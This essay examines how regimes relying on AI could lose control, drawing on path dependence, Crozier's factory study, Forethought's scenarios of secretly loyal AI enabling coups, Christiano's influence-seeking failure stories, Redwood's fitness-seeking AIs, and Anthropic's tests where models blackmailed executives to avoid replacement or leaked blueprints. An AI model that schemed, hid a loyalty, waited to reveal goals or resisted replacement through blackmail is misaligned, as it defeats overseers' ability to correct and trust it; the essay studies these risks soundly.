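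Harari also cites Facebook's automatic playing of videos in Myanmar, where conspiracy theories on the site fuelled an ethnic cleansing campaign against the Rohingya minority in 2016 and 2017. In the interview with Spotmedia, he reports Facebook's internal research estimates that the algorithm started 53 percent of videos watched there, and that 70 percent of the views of one hateful video came from automatic play. The algorithm's assigned goal, to make people spend more time on Facebook, seemed harmless, and users could have stopped any of these videos. The figures show how often the videos people watched had played automatically, but not how far they changed people's beliefs.

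The sheer number of decisions a regime makes gives defaults great influence. Suppose the council's system makes 10,000 routine decisions a month about patrols, permits and travel bans, and the council has time to review 100. Even if the council reversed all 100, the other 9,900 would stand. The effect is stronger when a default works in only one direction. Suppose the system adds 1,000 names a month to a watch list, and a name comes off only when a person reviews it. With 100 reviews a month, the list would grow by at least 900 names a month, even if nobody on the council wanted it to.

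But defaults can also give a ruler more control. The council could order that names expire after a year unless someone renews them, and that one change would affect every later entry. Harari himself thinks that biased code is in some ways easier to correct than biased people, who may keep a prejudice after admitting to it. A council that regularly examined the rules could therefore govern 10,000 decisions better than it could by reviewing each one or employing a large staff of clerks. It loses control if it stops examining the rules, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. A state that came to see human input as a source of error and delay might design its procedures to avoid it, and officials would then have fewer chances to notice what the defaults were.

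### How early choices limit later ones

The council could have avoided relying on one AI for everything, but it made a series of smaller decisions, each of which may have made the next easier to justify. Economists use the term *path dependence* for cases where early choices determine the outcome by making later alternatives harder to adopt. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, introduces the idea with an island where cars arrive for the first time and no law sets which side of the road to use. Each side becomes more attractive as more drivers choose it, so everyone eventually drives on the same side, and an event as small as a dog running into the road on the first morning might decide which.

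His formal model has two new technologies, A and B, and many people whose old equipment is wearing out. When a person's equipment fails, he must choose A or B and keep it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They also benefit from every earlier adoption of the technology they choose, because experience has improved it. An outside observer does not know the order in which people will choose, so to him each new person is equally likely to prefer A or B.

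Suppose people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Each person values his favourite at 10 points more than the other, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 2 points to its value. At first, everyone chooses his favourite, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each arrival. If A happens to get six adoptions ahead, its lead adds 12 points, which outweighs the 10-point preference of those who favour B. Every new arrival then chooses A, and its lead keeps growing. The same happens for B if it gets six ahead. More generally, if *p* is the strength of a person's preference and *r* is the benefit from each earlier adoption, he abandons his favourite once the other technology leads by more than *p*/*r*.

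Mathematicians call A's lead a *random walk*, because each step depends on chance, and call the points at which the contest ends *absorbing barriers*. The lead will almost certainly reach one of them eventually, but no one can predict which. Arthur points out that the winning technology may be worse than the other would have become with the same number of users, and that a small tax or subsidy will not reverse the result once one technology is far ahead. He adds that early chance events continue to matter, whereas they average out in markets where popularity makes a technology less attractive, as can happen with hydroelectric power when the best dam sites run out.

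Arthur assumes that the technologies compete only in an "unconscious, passive sense" and that nobody owns them or promotes them strategically. His model is therefore a clear case of rational individual choices producing an outcome that nobody aims at.

The council's ministries could follow the same pattern when they choose between human analysts and AI. Each ministry that chooses AI gives the engineers more experience and produces records in the system's format. The next ministry then has more reason to choose AI, so that it can exchange files with the others. *Path Dependence* explains that railways face a similar choice, because a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it. Expectations can have an effect even earlier. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and individuals will invest less in skills they expect AI to replace, and that the resulting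 shortage of skilled people will make replacement more likely. Talented students might avoid the council's police academies for years before the council decided to close them.

Unlike the adopters in Arthur's model, who each choose once and only for themselves, a ruler can order everyone to change at the same time, just as a government could tell all the island's drivers to switch sides on the same night. An autocracy might therefore escape a bad choice more easily than a market, if it had the means to switch and knew that a better alternative existed. But the council might not know this, because after ten years without human analysts, it would have no record of how well they would have performed with ten more years of training.

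### A standard that drifts

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these mechanisms can combine. Suppose the council uses a scale from 0 to 100 to measure how readily its police detain people, with higher numbers meaning harsher treatment. The standard begins at 50. Every three months, engineers retrain the AI on officials' latest decisions, and the AI recommends a standard for the next three months.

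The records have a gap. They include crimes committed by suspects whom the police released, but not the harm done to innocent people whom the police detained. Each retrained version therefore recommends a standard 1 point harsher than the current one. Officials are cautious and move only 30 percent of the way. In the first round, the AI recommends 51 and they settle on 50.3. In the second, it recommends 51.3 and they settle on 50.6. If *s* is the current standard, the next one is

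*s* + 0.3 × [(*s* + 1) − *s*] = *s* + 0.3.

After 20 rounds, or five years, the standard has moved from 50 to 56. No recommendation was more than 1 point from the standard at the time. The last one, 56.7, was 6.7 points harsher than the original standard, and the council might well have refused it in the first year. The standard moved steadily in the direction the AI recommended, even though the officials mostly resisted its advice.

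Suppose instead that the AI had a fixed target and recommended 56 in every round. Its first recommendation would be 6 points above the current standard, which officials would be more likely to notice. If they still moved 30 percent of the way each time, the standard would rise by 1.8 points in the first round, then more slowly as the gap closed, and level off at 56. The AI that always recommends 1 point above the latest standard has no such limit, and by the fortieth round it would have helped to move the standard to 62.

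Random errors would have a third effect, making the standard wander in no set direction. If each recommendation were equally likely to be 1 point harsher or milder than the current standard, the standard's average movement would be zero, but in any one country it would probably end up some distance from where it began.

| Rounds | AI always 1 point harsher | AI with a fixed target of 56 | AI with random errors (typical distance, either way) |
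|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 1.9 |

The table gives movement from the original standard in points, and the last column gives the typical distance as a standard deviation. The random errors accumulate because of retraining. If the errors were centred on the original standard of 50, the pull back towards it would keep the typical distance at about 0.4 points, however many rounds passed.

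The steady drift is faster when officials defer more. If they moved 10 percent of the way towards each recommendation, the standard would rise by 2 points in 20 rounds, and if they accepted every recommendation in full, it would rise by 20. Experiments and field studies are needed to find out how far real officials follow machines.

The result also assumes that nobody compares the current standard with the original. Suppose officials kept a written copy of the first year's standard and, in each round, also moved the current standard a tenth of the way back towards it. Once the standard was 3 points too harsh, the correction of 0.3 would equal the push from the AI, and the drift would stop. Even a weak correction limits how far the standard can move. The AI's records cannot be used for this correction, because they change along with the decisions.

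### A loss without a winner

When the council bargained with an AI that had goals, the AI gained what the council conceded, but nobody gains in this way from the drift. If the council wanted a standard of 50, it now runs a harsher regime than it intended, yet the AI has gained nothing. If the AI had been trained on records with a different gap, it would have recommended milder treatment without resistance.

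The drift is an *unintended shift of control*, meaning that what determines a regime's decisions changes without any person or AI aiming for it. In the first year, the council's wishes explained how readily the police detained people, but after five years, an omission in the records explains part of it. A ruler can lose control in this sense without anyone else gaining it, just as a driver whose steering fails loses control of the car without a passenger taking over.

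A ruler can pay, divide or dismiss ambitious generals, but none of these methods would affect the drift, because there is no one to pay or dismiss. Overthrowing the council might not affect it either. If a rival faction seized the capital and kept the same AI, records and retraining schedule, its own standard would rise by 0.3 points a round.

A police chief whose budget depends on the number of detentions would still benefit as the standard rose. Barry would call him lucky, not powerful, as long as he had done nothing to cause the rise. But if he had persuaded the engineers to leave wrongful detentions out of the records, the drift would serve his purposes, and the council would have lost control to him.

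### Cowen's question

In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?*, the economist Tyler Cowen objects to the gradual disempowerment thesis. He calls the thesis one of the smarter arguments he has seen but is far from convinced, and he asks when humans were ever in control. The same question applies to rulers. Kings and dictators have always relied on officials who chose what to report and whom to recommend. A human personnel office with a slight preference for harsh governors could also shift a country's police by 6 points in five years, and the ruler might not notice any sooner.

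Cowen also doubts that AI systems would act together against people. He points out that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a society that coordinates against him, but that such coordination hardly ever happens. He expects AI in China and AI in America to collude very little. Because people can already copy advanced AI models cheaply, he expects ownership to be widespread, with "checks and balances forever".

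The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answers him in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He argues that the thesis does not require AI systems to collude, revolt or even disobey. He accepts that no single body was ever in control, but he says human preferences shaped events more than anything else did, though some people's counted for much more than others'. Governments and economies needed human cooperation, and people could change or replace them when they failed people badly enough. On this view, AI threatens people's ability to correct a system that has gone wrong, which they could have without ever having been fully in charge. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about the worst regimes in history, which still relied on people and eventually collapsed if they could not meet basic human needs.

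This is a good answer for citizens, but a ruler's position is different, because the cooperation that protected citizens often frustrated him. The best version of the reply for him is that his errors used to come from many sources. Suppose 30 provincial personnel officers each have their own prejudices. If these are independent, they partly cancel out, and the typical error in the national average is less than a fifth of one officer's. If one AI makes the choices for all 30 provinces, its bias affects every appointment and nothing cancels it. The ruler never had complete control over the officers, but he could discover a problem when two of them disagreed, and he loses that chance with a single AI.

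This difference matters less if the human officials were not really independent. Officials who all suppress bad news because their superiors demand stability also share a bias, and an AI might do better than them. Cowen's question is therefore partly historical, and neither he nor his critics measure how much control past rulers had over their officials.

A council with only one AI can take little reassurance from the checks and balances he expects, but his view suggests that it should have more than one. Tang proposes something similar for individuals in the conversation Barmé published. A person with several assistants could have them compare their advice, and if one consistently gave bad advice, the others could warn her. The council could do the same with two independently trained systems. A growing gap between the standards they recommended would reveal the drift, unless both had learned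 from the same incomplete records.

Mowshowitz is less hopeful about rivalry between AI systems, because he expects competition to push their owners into giving them more freedom. If two ministries each had their own AI and competed for the council's favour, the one that waited for human approval would respond more slowly to each crisis. The council might reward the faster ministry, which would encourage the other to stop waiting too. The two systems could then expose each other's mistakes, but fewer people would be left in either ministry to act on them.

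## The view that the leverage belongs to the people behind the AI

According to this view, a regime that can't do without an AI comes to depend on whoever can withhold, alter or interpret it. Those people have their own aims, even if the AI has none. Engineers repair and retrain the council's system, a supplier may own it, officials write its instructions, and somebody has to explain its output to the council. The AI is then like any other machine that only a few people know how to run. One of the best-known studies of this kind of power is about cigarette-making machines.

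### The mechanics who ran the workshop

In *O Fenômeno Burocrático*, the Portuguese edition of a 1963 study, the French sociologist Michel Crozier describes a state-owned manufacturer he calls the Industrial Monopoly. Kuty (1997), in *L'analyse stratégique crozérienne et la nouvelle approche des intérêts*, identifies it as SEITA, the maker of Gauloises and Gitanes.

Impersonal rules governed almost everything in its thirty or so factories. A factory director could not choose his workers, dismiss them or do much to promote them, and seniority decided who worked at which machine. Crozier found a good deal of resentment between the production workers, most of them women, and the mechanics who maintained their machines. As Kuty explains, a sociologist would expect such a workplace to be calm, because no one has favours to grant.

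The machines stopped unusually often because the raw material varied in quality. The rules covered what happened after a stoppage, but they could not fix when one would occur or how long the repair would take. If a repair was slow, the production workers might have to work harder to make up the lost output, and a long stoppage could send them to worse-paid jobs in another workshop or break up their teams. Only the mechanics could repair the machines, and each had sole charge of a few, usually three. The workshop head supervised the production workers, but he could not order a mechanic to hurry, because the mechanics answered to the factory's technical engineer.

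The mechanics protected this position. Kuty reports that they hid the machines' plans and passed on their methods by word of mouth as they worked. Some workshop heads might have been able to do certain repairs, but the mechanics objected, citing the rule that reserved repairs for them. The mechanics also led the unions, to which three quarters of the production workers paid dues, according to *Les ateliers du Monopole Industriel*, a French teaching case based on Crozier's research. A production worker who wanted her union to act against a slow mechanic would therefore have had to ask his colleagues.

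Crozier points out that other factories, in France and abroad, had comparable stoppages and dealt with them much better. The Monopoly's dependence on its mechanics therefore came from how it organised repairs as well as from the machines. The council could make the same mistake if it let one small team keep the only working knowledge of its AI.

### How Crozier established it

Crozier's team studied three factories in the Paris region closely and about two thirds of the Monopoly's factories more quickly. After a month-long pilot study elsewhere, the researchers observed work in the three factories. They interviewed about one production worker in six, half the mechanics, the workshop heads and the managers, and then discussed the results with each group.

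Production workers were asked whether the mechanics repaired broken machines as fast as they could. Of the 92 who answered in the workshops where stoppages mattered most, 33 percent said the mechanics did what they could, 55 percent said that it depended and that some mechanics were much less helpful than others, and 12 percent said the mechanics did not do what they should. Yet three quarters of the women said they got on well with their own mechanic.

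Crozier concluded that the women found it hard to criticise a man they depended on. He supported this by comparing machine operators, who dealt with the mechanics directly, with the workers who collected the products or moved materials. Among the operators, 45 percent said the mechanics did what they could and 5 percent said the mechanics didn't care. Among the others, 25 percent gave each answer. The operators also complained more than the others about the technical service as a whole, which fits Crozier's explanation better than the possibility that they knew better how hard the mechanics worked.

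The other groups' answers supported the same conclusion. Most mechanics described the production workers as careless, in much the same terms as the workshop heads, although the women were not the mechanics' subordinates. When Crozier asked the workshop heads whether the mechanics made it harder for them to exercise authority, 17 percent said yes and more than a third refused to answer.

This is good evidence that the women felt dependent and that the mechanics behaved like superiors. It is weaker evidence of what the mechanics gained, because Crozier recorded opinions, not repair times. He also regretted underestimating how much individual mechanics mattered. He had sampled mechanics and production workers separately, so he couldn't match a mechanic's answers with those of the women who relied on him, or test whether the women who treated their mechanic best got their machines back soonest.

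His own dealings with the mechanics are a clearer example of leverage. During a two-week preparatory stay at the first factory, his team paid more attention to the production workers. The mechanics felt left out and boycotted the survey, despite assurances from the unions. Since they could refuse to be interviewed, the team began at another factory instead. There it explained its plans to all the mechanics at a preliminary meeting, and nobody objected. The mechanics at the first factory cooperated only after the interviews at the second had gone well. The concession was small, a meeting and some recognition of who really mattered in the workshop, but the researchers had to make it to get their data.

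### What the mechanics could not get

The mechanics' power had limits. They could demand only so much deference, because an operator who could not bear her mechanic could move to a collecting job for slightly lower pay, and many women had done so. The mechanics also wanted the chance to compete for posts as assistant engineers, but the Monopoly's system ruled this out. Managers offered them jobs as workshop heads instead, which they refused.

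One likely reason is that the people who could have changed the promotion rules did not suffer much from the stoppages. Crozier notes that the Monopoly's revenue depended mainly on the government's tax decisions, and that production costs were small by comparison. A broken machine disrupted an operator's week but hardly affected the ministry. The mechanics therefore had leverage over operators but very little over the state.

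If the council's security system stopped during a riot, the council itself could fall before the engineers repaired it. Engineers who could cause or prolong such a stoppage would have leverage over the people at the top, which Crozier's mechanics never had.

The council could also threaten its engineers in ways that a factory director could not threaten mechanics who had jobs for life. It could imprison engineers, or reward anyone who reported a colleague. But such threats work best when the council can tell whether someone has obeyed. If an engineer says a fault will take a week to fix, the council needs another expert to check whether it would take only an hour. The mechanics hid their plans to prevent this kind of check.

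They were also unusually united. Crozier discussed the results with seven of them, most of whom had earlier given lukewarm opinions of their trade in private. As a group, they let the proudest speak for everyone, even though they knew Crozier had seen their answers. A council that wanted to break such a group would do better to train another team than to frighten its members.

### Control over what others cannot predict

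In *Actors and Systems*, Crozier and Friedberg (1980) turned the factory study into a general account of power in organisations. They argue that any problem people must solve together contains some uncertainty, and that those best able to deal with it have an advantage over the rest. The people who control most of the crucial uncertainties get the upper hand.

This explains why being useful is not enough to give someone leverage. The Monopoly's workshop heads kept the accounts and ordered supplies, and the factory could not have run without that work. But the work was predictable, so doing it well brought them no influence. In the council's case, an engineer who could explain why the system had suddenly marked a loyal general as a threat would have a great deal of leverage, while the technician who replaces worn-out drives on schedule would have little.

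Crozier and Friedberg add that an organisation can create its own uncertainties to balance those that come from its equipment. It does this by deciding who has authority, who receives which information and what the law allows. If a manager controls promotions, his staff can't be sure of theirs and have a reason to please him. The Monopoly had given up most of this power by deciding careers by rule, so repairing machines was the one important task that somebody could still do well or badly at his own discretion. Crozier and Friedberg warn that privileges will multiply if an organisation does too little to regulate such power, but that trying too hard to suppress it may create an artificial power that is worse.

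A regime that automates its security service could repeat the Monopoly's experience on a larger scale. It would take discretion away from thousands of officers, and the only people left with any would be the few who looked after the AI.

### Withholding, altering and interpreting

A mechanic's power came from withholding something. An engineer who refused to restart the council's system, or a supplier who cut off access to it, would be doing the same, and could ask for better terms just as an AI with goals could in the bargaining example. But the council would notice at once and learn whom it needs to replace.

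Someone who can alter the system doesn't have to ask the regime for anything. Suppose an engineer's brother scores 88 out of 100 as a candidate for governor, and the lowest-scoring of the three candidates sent to the council has 90. If the engineer adds three points for service in the district where his brother worked, his brother reaches the list. The council might still choose someone else. But if the engineer leaves the rule in place for ten years, men who served there will have many more chances to become governor than they otherwise would.

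The officials who write the system's instructions can do this openly. If the order is to watch "people with suspicious foreign contacts," somebody has to decide whether a cousin abroad is enough. That decision may put 50,000 more people under surveillance without a council vote. Forethought describes a military version of this problem, in which developers train combat robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't make clear which comes first. The robots then follow some illegal orders. Anyone who had settled that question while drafting the instructions would have decided how much force the ruler could use against his opponents.

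Interpretation matters most when the ruler can't read the output himself. Crozier saw a human version of this in a public accounting agency he also studied. Its senior managers had to rely on subordinates who had an interest in disguising the facts. The necessary information stayed with people who could not make decisions and did not reach those who could. If a manager confided in a few trusted subordinates, the others accused the manager of favouritism, so most managers fell back on rules and precedents.

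Suppose the council's system raises a province's risk score from 55 to 70. The chief analyst tells the council this means the governor is disloyal, though he knows the score rose after local police changed how they record thefts. He hasn't tampered with the system, and its score may be accurate for what it measures. He gains influence because the council trusts the AI and relies on him to interpret it. He might gain it even without understanding the system, as long as the council believed he did.

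### Loyal to whom

Forethought's report describes three ways advanced AI could help a small group seize power. These ways have different effects on a ruler who already holds power.

The first, which Forethought calls singular loyalty, is open obedience to one leader, which would protect a ruler from his own staff. Forethought expects leaders to push for it even if they aren't planning a coup, because obedient systems are useful to them every day. A crisis would help them get it, since a country at war might deploy military AI without much scrutiny.

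The ruler would still need people to build this loyalty into the system and keep it there through each update. His protection would be only as reliable as they were, unless he could check their work himself.

Such checks would have to detect secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve the institution that uses it while advancing someone else's interests. Forethought thinks the heads of leading AI companies are the most likely to arrange this, although a government official, a senior employee or a foreign enemy could also try. In its main scenario, a chief executive replaces human developers with AI systems that obey him. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation does the same with the next. A later generation then helps to build military systems, which the armed forces buy and deploy without knowing that the systems are loyal to him.

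A ruler who bought such a system would depend on a supplier he might not suspect instead of generals he could watch. The system could also give him misleading advice, or deliberately work badly for him and well for whoever secretly controlled it. The supplier would not need to threaten him, and he might believe he controlled his security forces until they turned on him.

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that developers could already train AI to deceive users about its intentions, but that such deception was crude and easy to discover. Building a secret loyalty into a prominent system also took so much technical work that someone would probably notice. Forethought expects both obstacles to shrink as AI takes over AI development, although detection may improve too. It worries most about a company far ahead of its rivals, because that company might be the only one with the expertise to inspect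 its own products. A council with a single supplier could face the same problem from the start.

The third danger is exclusive access, when a few people have AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking. If the ruler has this access, he could ask the AI for political advice on getting loyal systems into the army and technical advice on whether they would obey him. If the supplier instead keeps its best systems to itself, the ruler's experts may be unable to detect a secret loyalty or stop an attack on his military networks.

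Forethought combines all three in an invented story about a government project led by a Dr Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. The armed forces put these systems through security tests and deploy them. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House, and the generals cannot call them off. The story illustrates the trade-off in automating the armed forces, which removes both the soldiers who might have disobeyed the president and those who might have defended him. It is not evidence that such a coup will happen.

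Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and that no one person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Having several suppliers would make it harder for any one of them to hold a ruler to ransom or take over his whole security service. But if he could not direct enough force to stage a coup, he could not be sure of suppressing everyone who opposed him. The best protection from his supplier would therefore restore part of the restraint he had hoped to escape by automating.

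### When the people behind the AI have little power

This view is weakest when the people behind the AI can't steer it. The council's engineers might be able to copy, restart and retrain the system without knowing why it preferred one candidate to another. They could still threaten to stop work, but they could not reliably get their friends appointed. Retraining the system to favour one district might make it favour several others they had not considered. Crozier's mechanics had power because they could end a stoppage. If nobody had known how to repair the machines, the women would have feared breakdowns just as much, but they would have had no reason to please anyone.

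The slow drift in the council's detention standard is an even harder case for this view. The engineers have the power to stop the drift by correcting the gap in the records that causes it, but they don't know the gap exists, so they haven't chosen the outcome. If someone told them about the gap, they would be able to use that power.

Forethought's own scenario raises a similar doubt about the chief executive. If AI systems do all the work of inserting a secret loyalty, he has to trust that they made their successors loyal to him. He may be no better able to check this than the ruler is. If the systems had goals of their own, they could be using him.

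A supplier may also need the council as much as the council needs the supplier. Suppose it built the system to the council's specifications and earns 90 percent of its income from the council. Cutting off the service would ruin the supplier, so the council may reasonably doubt a threat to do so. But mutual dependence doesn't always give both sides equal leverage. If the supplier could survive a month without payment and the council might not survive a week without police, the supplier would have the advantage in a short crisis. The council might have it in negotiations over next year's contract, when it has time to look for another supplier.

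The people behind the AI may not act together either. The supplier, the engineers and the chief analyst each have some power over the council, but they may want different things. If the engineers can expose the analyst's false explanations, and the supplier can replace the engineers, the council may be able to play them off against each other, as rulers have long done with generals. The council would lose this option if one company supplied the system, maintained it and provided the experts who interpreted it.

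### How to tell leverage from drift

Suppose the council discovers that 60 percent of its new governors come from one academy, which trained only 20 percent of the qualified candidates. The engineers might have arranged this, or the system might have learned to favor the academy from old records without anyone intending it. The academy's graduates benefit either way, so the council can't tell which happened by looking at who gained.

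Dismissing the engineers would not settle the question either, because any hidden bonus they had added for the academy would still be in the system after they left. A better test would be to have outsiders build a new system from the same records, using the methods the engineers say they used. If the new system also chose the academy's graduates 60 percent of the time, the cause would probably be the records or the methods. If it chose them 20 percent of the time, the council should look at what the engineers had changed.

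Someone with an interest in the result might have compiled the records. The council would need to know who decided what to include, when they decided it, and whether anyone objected. A gap that dates from an old filing system suggests an accident, but if somebody removed 300 unfavourable reports on the academy's graduates a month before a retraining, the council would have reason to question that person.

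How people respond to a rival is also informative. The council could order its engineers to write down their methods and train a second team. Engineers with no leverage to protect might dislike the extra work, but they would lose little by complying. Those who relied on being irreplaceable would have a reason to delay, leave things out of the manual or insist that nobody else could learn the job. Honest engineers may also warn that a new team will make mistakes, so a single objection proves little. Stronger evidence would be that they hid documents, as the mechanics did, or that they or the supplier raised their demands whenever the council lost an alternative.

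None of these tests would reliably expose a well-made secret loyalty. A system designed to wait for a signal could treat every candidate fairly for years, and engineers who knew nothing about the loyalty could hand over complete and honest manuals. The outsiders' version might also behave differently for innocent reasons, since two systems trained on the same records can disagree. The council would be looking for an instruction that had not yet affected any decision, and it might have to ask the supplier for help.

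## The view that dependence and AI goals work together

Some writers expect a regime to come to depend on AI first, for ordinary reasons, and the AI's goals to matter afterwards. They therefore see no need to choose between an AI that seeks power and a regime that loses control by accident. A secret loyalty or a goal of the AI's own could go unused for years. If the AI later acquired or revealed a goal, dependence that nobody planned would give it leverage. Replacing people with AI would add to the danger, because people whom a ruler can't do without also limit what a misaligned AI can do. The AI might not need large ambitions, since a system trained to win approval or stay in use could behave as if it were bargaining.

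### Christiano's two failures

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tells the story in two parts, the first about measurement. Machine learning tries a huge number of strategies and keeps those that score well, so it works best on goals that people can measure quickly. Reported crime, for example, is easier to measure than crime prevented. Christiano expects automated law enforcement to reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens.

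People could correct such problems for a while by choosing better measures. But as the arrangement grew more complicated, choosing the measures would become too hard for them. They would hand that job to machine learning too, which would again aim at something easy to measure. Christiano doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

This is harder to fix than the drift in the council's detention standard, which would stop once someone corrected the records. If the council's engineers reward the system for low incident numbers and the council opens a telephone line for complaints, the calls raise the incident count and lower the system's score until it finds a way to reduce them. Training then rewards the system for getting around each new repair, even though the system isn't hostile to the council.

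Christiano's second part is about AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wanted influence would perform well because good work would help it gain more. Its scores would look the same as those of a system that simply did its job. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. One reason to expect them is that influence is useful for many different goals. But developers improve systems in small steps, and might reach one that does roughly the right thing before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated enough to score well. Christiano considers it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

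The second failure develops during the first. An influence-seeking system would begin by making itself useful, for example by giving sensible policy advice so that officials consulted it more widely. A ruler would see only a growing list of tasks done well. Christiano thinks cooperation would bring the system more influence than defiance as long as people could recover from many automated systems failing together. Once they no longer could, defiance might bring more. He expects this change to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery would be hardest. It could also come without violence, if military leaders issued an order, found that the machines ignored it, and discovered that they relied on the same machines to respond.

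Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, points out that the first part of Christiano's account does not explain clearly why the bad outcome would become permanent. Influence-seeking is one possible reason, since a system that wanted to keep its position would resist correction. But Christiano offers a chain of plausible steps without evidence of how likely each one is, and he accepts that any precise picture of such a catastrophe is very unlikely to come true.

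### When a goal arrives late

When the imaginary council dismissed its old staff, it raised the amount an AI with goals could obtain under an equal split from 10 to 40. If the AI had no goals at the time, it gained nothing. But the effect of the dismissals outlasts any one version of the software. If the engineers install an upgrade with goals five years later, it can demand 40 immediately, although it did nothing to cause the dependence.

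Let *q* be the probability that the system has a bargaining goal or will acquire one. If the AI's own fallback is 0, the council's expected concessions are

*q* × *b* × (*V* − *f*),

where *V* is the value of the service, *f* is the council's fallback and *b* is the AI's share of the gain. With *q* at 10 percent and an equal split, the expected concessions are 1 while the old staff are available and 4 after they have gone. The council could halve the second figure by making the AI half as likely to have a goal. It could also halve it by rebuilding its fallback from 20 to 60. Better training of the AI and a reserve of trained officers therefore protect against the same loss, and each matters less as the other improves. (The formula covers only concessions. The council could still lose control through drift if *q* were zero.)

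The formula also treats the two causes as separate, which is probably too optimistic. Each time engineers retrain or replace the system, a goal could appear. The longer the council relies on the system, the more times this retraining or replacement happens, and the fewer people remain who could notice such a goal.

An AI with a goal would also have a reason to wait. In the first year a demand would bring it at most 20, and the council could recall its officers and retrain the system. Good behaviour in the early years is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the council initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its AI has a goal. If nine out of ten AIs with goals would reveal them within ten years, ten years of good behaviour should lower the council's estimate to about 1 percent. If only one in ten would, because the others gain by waiting, the estimate should fall only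 to about 9 percent.

### People as a check on the machine

A misaligned AI that needs people to carry out its decisions can do only what they will go along with. In its first year, the council's AI would have needed human officers to arrest the council, and some of them would have asked who gave the order. Ten years later it directs the drones itself, so the officers the council feared can no longer protect the council from it.

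*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about AI companies that use their most advanced systems internally. A company might unknowingly replace its human safety researchers with a "scheming" system, which covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. The system could then gather access and resources through its ordinary work, and the people who might have detected it would no longer be doing safety research.

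In his recorded talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed with an audience member that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each deployment. He also said that some risk would remain if almost any one of the factors he discussed were absent. On that view, removing people increases a risk that also has other causes.

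In an online discussion of Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, one participant applied the argument to coup leaders. A coup leader has to trust AI to take over the state for him, and he can't easily have people check it while it does so, because most people oppose his plan. This makes it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself. An established ruler is less exposed, since he can order an inspection openly and take his time over it. But if he automated because he distrusted his own officials, he may distrust the inspectors too.

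The same participant thought a successful coup would also be partly reassuring, because an AI that seized a country and handed it to the man who had asked for it would apparently have done what he intended. Another participant doubted this, because a misaligned AI might keep using a human leader for as long as he was helpful, for example in dealing with foreign governments, while he believed he was in charge. His evidence would have the same weakness as the council's ten quiet years, since a loyal AI and a patient misaligned one would have behaved alike up to that point.

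### Between no aims and a wish to rule

The AIs discussed so far either had a goal worth bargaining for or had none. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes motives between these two. It uses "fitness-seeking" for a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation. One such AI might want a high reward for its present task, and another might want its developers to keep using it. Neither needs to control a country to get what it wants, unlike a "classic schemer," whose goals require control over the whole world's resources.

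Redwood Research considers fitness-seekers safer in several respects. Developers can often give them what they want without giving up much. Copies of the same system may not help each other, because a copy that cares only about its own reward would report another copy to get that reward. Many are also too short-sighted to hide what they are doing, so people would probably notice some misbehaviour early.

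These protections are weakest for a system that wants to do the work itself for as long as the deployment lasts. It might conceal anything that would lead developers to retrain or withdraw it. If it wanted the most important work, developers would have to give up a lot to satisfy it.

The council could produce such a system without meaning to. Its engineers might keep whichever version the council overruled least often and retrain the others. A version that aimed to stay in use would write reports the council liked and play down its own errors. If asked whether a second, independent system was worth the money, it would say no. It would never make a demand, but keeping it in use would leave the council with worse advice and a poorer fallback. A version without any aims might give the same advice if the engineers had already retrained the versions that recommended competitors.

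An AI that starts with modest motives may not keep them. Redwood Research worries that one copy might adopt an ambitious goal while working on a difficult task and pass it to others through shared memory. A rival could also win over a fitness-seeker by offering it a small amount of what it seeks. If a council's AI worked for high scores, the council would need to know who else could award them. A much more capable system might decide that taking control was the most reliable way to secure even a small reward. Redwood Research calls this analysis speculative and expects that much of it could be wrong.

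### Tests in which models made threats

Experiments give some idea of whether it is realistic to assume an AI has no goals. *Agentic misalignment* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, tested 16 models from several developers. In the main scenario, each model managed email for a fictional company. The messages showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model later that day.

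Anthropic varied two conditions. In some runs the model faced replacement, and in others emails made clear that it would stay. In some runs it had an assigned goal, usually to serve American interests, that conflicted with the company's new direction. A second scenario gave the models a chance to leak confidential blueprints to a rival company that shared their goal. Anthropic ran each model 100 times in each condition. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each of six models did harm.

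| Model | Blackmail, facing replacement and a goal conflict | Blackmail, facing replacement only | Leaking, facing a goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

When models faced neither replacement nor a goal conflict, none blackmailed anyone, and only one run produced a leak. When they faced replacement but had no goal to defend, GPT-4.1 almost never resorted to blackmail, while Claude Opus 4 usually did. Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the blackmail in these replacement-only runs came from a desire for self-preservation. Some models seemed to reason, wrongly, that the company needed them, and others distrusted the information in the emails.

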